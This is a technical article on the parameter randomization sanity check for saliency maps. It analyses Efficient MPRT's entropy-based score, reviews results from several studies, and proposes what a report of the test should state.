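### Efficient MPRT

Hedström and colleagues proposed a second version of the test alongside Smooth MPRT, the version that averages out noise. Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex a map becomes after complete randomization:

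$$\hat q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map, $\hat e$ is the random network's map, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores. To compute it, the tester sorts the scores into $B$ bins and finds the share $p_i$ of scores in each bin:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero if all the scores fall in one bin and highest if they are spread evenly over all bins. Hedström and colleagues used 100 bins. They reasoned that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered. A positive score means that complexity rose, as they expect with a faithful method.

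Suppose there are four bins, and the trained network's map has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while the random network's map has shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The entropies are 0.94 and 1.33, which gives a score of 0.42.

The test requires only two maps per image, does not depend on the order of the layers, and does not use similarity measures that give noise good scores. A method that returns unrelated noise for both networks scores about zero, because the two histograms are nearly the same. An edge detector also scores about zero, because its map does not change.

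A score of zero can also be misleading. Entropy ignores where the saliency values are, so if randomization moved every high value to a different part of the image, the map would highlight different regions but the score would be zero. A method that is sensitive to the weights can even get a negative score. If random output weights leave Grad-CAM with a blank map, all the map's values fall into one bin and $\hat q$ is −1. Efficient MPRT is therefore unsuitable as a binary check of whether maps depend on the weights.

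The score also depends on how concentrated the trained network's map was. With 100 bins, entropy cannot exceed $\log 100 \approx 4.6$, so a map with an initial entropy of 2 can score at most 1.3, while one with an initial entropy of 4 can score at most 0.15. Hedström and colleagues regard this initial entropy as an anchor that makes methods more comparable, but it gives sparse maps an advantage over noisy ones.

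That may help to explain a result from Hedström and colleagues, who tested ten methods and a set of random maps on four combinations of network and dataset. Efficient MPRT ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, which reverses the 2018 contrast. Guided backpropagation gives clean maps for a trained network, so their entropy has room to rise. Nie and colleagues also saw the missing background return when they randomized all of VGG-16, which would spread the scores over more bins. Gradient maps are noisy from the start, so their entropy has less room to rise. The reversal is therefore compatible with guided backpropagation ignoring the upper layers, since Efficient MPRT always resets the lower layers as well.

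No method did best on every task, and none reached maximum entropy even after complete randomization. Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods do poorly in absolute terms. But maximum entropy is a questionable ideal, because a random network still responds to the image in a particular way. The gradient map of even a single random filter traces edges, so a faithful map of a random network can have plenty of structure.

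To find out whether the new test is more reliable, they used the same perturbations and the same summary score from 0 to 1 as for Smooth MPRT. Efficient MPRT scored higher than the original test in 12 of 16 settings, of which these are four:

| Network and dataset | Methods | Efficient MPRT | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | GradientSHAP, integrated gradients | 0.690 ± 0.051 | 0.550 ± 0.030 |
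| LeNet, Fashion MNIST | The same two | 0.625 ± 0.002 | 0.594 ± 0.088 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | The same two | 0.577 ± 0.047 | 0.576 ± 0.045 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | The same two | 0.548 ± 0.032 | 0.523 ± 0.043 |

Efficient MPRT's improvement over the original test exceeds both standard deviations in only five of the 16 settings, all of them with LeNet, a small convolutional network. Averaged over the eight ImageNet settings, the scores are practically equal, at 0.625 for Efficient MPRT and 0.623 for the original test. Hedström and colleagues also used complete randomization in the original test for this comparison, so the gains come from replacing the similarity measure and not from avoiding cascading randomization.

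Klotz and colleagues applied Efficient MPRT to three collections of satellite images and found a mean reliability of 0.68, among the highest of the ten evaluation measures they tried. But they also included random maps as a baseline:

| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Occlusion | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
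| LRP | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Random maps | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The raw formula would give random maps a score near zero, so these values are probably rescaled and only their order is informative. Random maps match or beat at least one real method on every dataset. On DeepGlobe, they beat both occlusion and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses when parts of the image are hidden.

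The reliability score shows that a test behaves consistently under perturbation, but not that it measures the right thing. Klotz and colleagues make the same point and call such results indicative rather than definitive. A test can therefore have a good reliability score and still rank noise above a method that responds to the network. In the experiments by Hedström and colleagues, random maps ranked lower under Efficient MPRT than under the original test, but in some settings they still ranked above LRP-ε, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

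### Why every method can pass the binary check

Hedström and colleagues count every method they tested as passing the binary check, because all the maps changed to some degree. This includes guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues reported as failing in 2018. The two verdicts differ because they are based on different layers, orders of randomization and thresholds.

The 2018 failure has held up only for the upper layers, whereas Hedström and colleagues randomized whole networks. The order of randomization matters because it determines which layers change first. In their own top-down runs, guided backpropagation and a form of LRP that passes on only positive contributions seemed "almost unaffected" by the weights. Both changed more in the bottom-up runs.

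The threshold makes the largest difference. If a method is deterministic and the tester keeps the input and all settings fixed, any difference between the maps beyond rounding error proves that the method uses the weights. By that standard, an edge detector fails and nearly every real saliency method passes. Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know whether the maps change enough to be useful for debugging, which is a much stricter requirement. For guided backpropagation on VGG-16, the combinations give these answers:

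| Layers reset | Any change counts | Only a clear change counts |
|---|---|---|
| Top layers | Pass | Fail |
| All layers | Pass | Pass, judging by the maps of Nie and colleagues |

The binary check doesn't avoid the problems of measurement, because accepting any change tells the tester very little, and requiring a clear change means deciding what counts as clear. In Angelakis's experiment on medical images, one method combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients. After complete randomization, the method's maps had a cosine similarity of 1.000 to the originals but a rank correlation of −0.130. The method passes if reordering nearly equal scores counts as a change, but fails if the change has to be visible.

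A method can pass both the parameter and data randomization tests and still be useless for the task at hand, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out. Failing on one task also does not show that a method is insensitive to weights in general, as Chaszczewicz (2023) argues in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, based on Yona and Greenfeld's task experiments.

A method's maps can have a high similarity score after randomization even when the method cannot be insensitive to the model. KernelSHAP divides the image into regions of similar pixels, hides different combinations of them, and computes the regions' scores from the network's outputs alone. If those outputs change, the scores normally change too. *Playing the Network Backward* nevertheless reports a HOG correlation of 0.868 between KernelSHAP's maps for VGG-16 before and after randomization, but a rank correlation of only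 0.075. The regions come from the image, so their outlines stay in the same place whatever scores they receive. A tester who used HOG alone would wrongly conclude that KernelSHAP ignores the model.

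## How to report the test so that others can judge it

Changing the similarity measure, the treatment of signs or the choice of layers can turn a pass into a fail, so readers learn very little from the verdict alone. They need enough detail to repeat the test and to see whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result.

### The minimum report

| What to state | Why readers need it |
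|---|---|
| The network, and its accuracy before the test and after every step | An unchanged map counts against a method only if the reset changed the network's function |
| The layers, biases and normalization statistics reset, and the source of the new values | Trained leftovers keep learned information in the network |
| The order: complete, cascading, bottom-up or independent | A cascade from the top leaves the lowest filters trained until its last step |
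| The explained class, and whether it stayed fixed | Maps for two classes can differ even if the weights are the same |
| The saliency method's settings | They determine which method the test examined |
| Signed or absolute maps | Random output weights make signed correlations average zero for gradients |
| The combination of colour channels and the normalization | One extreme pixel can set the scale of a whole map |
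| The similarity measures, with their constants | SSIM values depend on the constants and the window |
| The chance floor | A similarity of 0.4 can be high for one method and the minimum for another |
| The numbers of images and of random draws | More images cannot make up for one unrepresentative draw |
| The spread between draws, separately from that between images | An average of zero can hide large positive and negative values |
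| The rule for pass or fail, fixed in advance | A tester with several measures could otherwise pick the one with the preferred verdict |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting a saliency method's settings, such as the reference input, the path from the reference to the actual input, and the quantity that the method passes down through the network. A randomization report should give the baseline and path for integrated gradients, and the rule for every layer for LRP, since users often mix rules. Klotz and colleagues, for example, use one LRP rule in each third of the network.

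A rule for pass or fail can be short. Suppose a tester resets all layers ten times and averages the absolute rank correlation between the maps before and after. The floor is the same measure computed between the trained network's map of one image and the random network's map of another. The method passes if its average is within 0.1 of the floor and fails if its average is above 0.7. Anything in between is undecided. With a floor of 0.12, an average of 0.45 would be undecided, because the maps react to the weights but keep much of their pattern.

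The limits of 0.1 and 0.7 are conventions, and other testers may prefer different ones. Writing them down before the test keeps the tester from changing them after seeing the results. The tester should apply the rule to signed and absolute maps separately, because integrated gradients can pass on one and not the other. A method that passes also needs the check with imperceptible input noise, since maps made of noise would pass too.

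### Software settings

Quantus, a software library of evaluation measures for explanations, includes versions of the test. Klotz and colleagues write that they ran their ten measures in Quantus "with default hyperparameters", but they do not list the values. They also modified the library to handle images with several labels, so a reader would need their code as well as the version number to reproduce their measurements.

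"Default settings" is a poor description of any test, because defaults belong to one version of the software and developers can change them in the next. A user should name the version and write out:

- the variant of the test and the order of the layers
- the similarity function or, for Efficient MPRT, the complexity function and the number of histogram bins
- whether the software takes absolute values, and how it normalizes the maps
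- how it draws the new weights, and from which seed
- how it turns the scores for several layers into one number

A saliency method can pass or fail the test depending on whether similarity is averaged over the cascade or measured only after complete randomization. If the similarities in a four-step cascade are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, their average is 0.63, but the value after complete randomization is 0.2. A paper that reports only "0.63" and another that reports only "0.2" could therefore be describing the same experiment.

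### Four recent papers

Four recent papers show how much readers can learn from reports of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies it to HiT, an image classifier with built-in saliency maps. Cedro and Chlebus compare networks of different sizes, and Klotz and colleagues compare saliency methods on satellite images. In *LAYER*, Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) use ultrasound scans of the lower back to find out which tissues a network relies on to detect myofascial pain, a common source of chronic back pain.

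| Study | Weights reset | Score | Images | Random draws | Chance floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Disentangling Visual Transformers* | Layers in turn, from the top | Absolute rank and Pearson correlation | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Cedro and Chlebus | Ten random layers | 1 minus absolute correlation | 32 per seed | Three seeds | None |
| Klotz and colleagues | All | Relative rise in entropy | 1,024 per dataset | Not stated | Random maps |
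| Zeng and colleagues | All, or only the classifier's | Average size of the scores | Not in the main text | Not stated | None |

None of the four main texts gives the network's accuracy after the reset or a numerical limit for passing.

HiT computes its class score as a sum of contributions from separate image patches, and its map shows these contributions. After randomization, both correlations were below 0.5, and they levelled off once the output layer was random. The test can't establish the conclusion in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", because dependence on the weights is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

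It is also unclear whether a value just below 0.5 is low. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six saliency methods to the same predictions and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between the maps. Two maps of one unchanged network can therefore differ this much when they come from different methods. Comparing maps from two random copies of HiT would have shown how low a value to expect from unrelated networks.

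In the description of the HiT test, "absolute rank correlation" could mean that the study compared the absolute values of the maps or that it took the absolute value of the correlation. The second reading seems more likely and would be the better choice, since random output weights can reverse HiT's map.

The text also describes a cascade, while the figure caption refers to randomizing "a layer". In a cascade, a plateau can mean that little similarity remained after the first reset. If each layer were randomized independently, a plateau would mean that resetting any one layer changes the map by about the same amount.

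Cedro and Chlebus reset ten layers whatever the network's depth. Judging by the networks' names, that is more than half the layers of ResNet-18 but only a tenth of those of ResNet-101. If every layer is equally likely to be drawn, the ten include the output layer in 56 per cent of draws for ResNet-18 and 10 per cent for ResNet-101. In both networks, however, the lowest reset layer is on average about a tenth of the way up, so the reset disturbs most of the forward computation. Reporting accuracy after the reset would have helped show whether the damage was comparable.

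They found that the maps of four of their five methods changed more in ResNet-101 than in ResNet-18, with Grad-CAM as the exception. The score for integrated gradients, for example, rose from 0.688 ± 0.01 to 0.803 ± 0.04. They also report more change in DenseNet-201 than in DenseNet-121 for all five methods, but this evidence is weaker because of the spread. The gradient scored 0.740 ± 0.04 in DenseNet-201 and 0.729 ± 0.01 in DenseNet-121, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Each seed also involves a newly trained network and new images, so the spread does not isolate the effect of the random weights.

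Two of the study's methods use random numbers. GradientSHAP, which is related to integrated gradients, samples noise and baselines, and feature permutation randomly swaps patches between images. Unless the study reused the same random numbers, two maps from the same unchanged network would differ. GradientSHAP's score of 0.930 on ViT-B/16 may therefore include some change that randomizing the weights did not cause. The study could have measured this change by computing the original map twice and comparing the results.

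Klotz and colleagues support their recommendation of Grad-CAM with a weighted average that includes the test, although LIME does no better than random maps on the test. Readers cannot tell how they rescaled the scores. Another measure in their table uses SSIM to compare the maps for two classes, and its formula gives low values to dissimilar maps. Random maps should therefore score near zero, but in the table they score 0.96 to 0.98, the highest values in the column. Klotz and colleagues must have reversed that score without saying so, and they may have transformed the entropy scores too.

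The label "MPRT" is also ambiguous. The formula and the result tables refer to Efficient MPRT, while the introduction and conclusion cite the 2018 paper. Klotz and colleagues attribute their reported running time of 11.1 seconds to recomputing the maps repeatedly, although Efficient MPRT needs only one new map per image. They do not say which saliency method they timed, even though one map takes 0.12 seconds with Grad-CAM and 28.6 seconds with LIME.

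### When only the size of the scores falls

Zeng and colleagues divide each scan into six tissues, including skin, fat, muscle and the deep fascial membrane, a sheet of connective tissue. They blank out one tissue at a time and measure how much the network's output changes. If $z(I)$ is the network's raw score for scan $I$, before it becomes a probability, and $I_t$ is the scan without tissue $t$, the saliency of the tissue is

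$$s_t = |z(I) - z(I_t)|$$

When Zeng and colleagues replaced the weights with random values, the average saliency fell from 0.125 to 0.0000845. They report this as a drop of more than 1,000-fold in the text and more than 2,400-fold in a figure caption, but the two averages give a factor of about 1,480. They conclude that their explanations come from what the network learned and not from the structure of the image.

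The drop doesn't show that, because multiplying the network's output $z$ by a constant $c$ multiplies every saliency score $s_t$ by $|c|$. If we multiply the trained network's final weights and bias by 0.000676, it still classifies every scan as before and relies on the same tissues, but its average saliency falls 1,480-fold.

For example, the paper's scores for ordinary ultrasound images are 0.420 for the deep fascial membrane, 0.279 for muscle and 0.209 for deep fat. Multiplying them by 0.000676 gives 0.000284, 0.000189 and 0.000141. The order and ratios stay the same, so a normalized map would not have changed.

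Random weights can easily shrink the output of a deep network, and this model has two networks where that can happen. The first computes a weight for every point of the scan and multiplies the scan by these weights, and the second classifies the result. One passage describes resetting the classifier, and another the whole model. If the reset included the first network, its random weights may have dimmed the entire scan before it reached the classifier.

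A better comparison would divide each tissue's score by the sum over all six tissues and compare these shares before and after randomization. The ranking could stay quite stable, because blanking out a large tissue changes more of the input. Zeng and colleagues attribute muscle's high score in ordinary ultrasound mainly to its volume, and a random network could rank muscle highly for the same reason.

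The rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of six values has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the comparison would need many scans and several random draws. It would probably show that the scores depend somewhat on the weights, since the method computes the scores entirely from the network's outputs. It is still unclear how much of the tissue ranking comes from learning and how much from anatomy.

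Without normalization, larger gradients alone will increase the distance between two saliency maps. Cedro and Chlebus also shuffled the pixels of each image and measured the distance between the maps before and after. For the gradient on ResNet-50, this distance was 0.003 without pretraining and 0.082 with it. They interpret the increase as greater sensitivity to the input, but they don't say whether they normalized the maps first.

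### How the 2018 verdicts have been retold

Later papers do not always report the original results accurately. Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, but Sixt and colleagues describe the paper as reporting a failure only for guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues found in their own experiments that deconvolution also fails. Adebayo and colleagues did not test deconvolution, so citing their paper for this failure is wrong.

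Authors can misreport passes in the same way. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites the 2018 paper as evidence that SmoothGrad passes both tests. Papers that cite the 2018 paper for the claim that guided backpropagation is completely invariant have a different problem, because its authors have withdrawn that claim.

The scores are also easy to misread because a better result can mean a lower or a higher number. A low similarity favours the method in the original test, but a high value favours it in Efficient MPRT and in the score that Cedro and Chlebus use. Anyone who collects results from several papers has to check the formula behind each one.

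A citation is safer if it names the network, the layers and the evidence as well as the method. "Guided backpropagation fails the sanity check" gives only the method and the verdict. "Resetting the top five layers of VGG-16 hardly changed the guided backpropagation map of one cat photograph" accurately describes what Nie and colleagues observed and shows how narrow that observation is.

### What "passes the sanity checks" is worth

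The phrase "passes the sanity checks" is ambiguous because papers use different checks. Adebayo and colleagues combined parameter randomization with training on shuffled labels. Cedro and Chlebus also describe two checks, but their second one shuffles the pixels of the test images. Passing one pair doesn't imply passing the other.

The evidence may also be only a few pictures. Gupta and Arora stated the claim in their paper's title and illustrated it with maps of example photographs. Negative verdicts can have an equally narrow basis, such as the single X-ray in the 2018 paper. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that judging explanations from a few examples is subjective and makes it easy to pick favourable cases. They add that developers who inspect their own system's explanations are prone to confirmation bias.

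Even without any such selection, a few pictures support only a weak claim. Suppose a tester picks $n$ images at random and the map changes clearly for all of them. The share of images for which it would not change could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 63 per cent for three images, 26 per cent for ten and 1 per cent for 300. These figures apply to one network and one draw of random weights, and hold only if the tester can reliably recognise a clear change.

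A few pictures are better for refuting a general claim than for supporting one. If the claim is that a method's maps never change when the model's parameters are randomized, one map that clearly changes disproves it, as happened with the 2018 claim about guided backpropagation.
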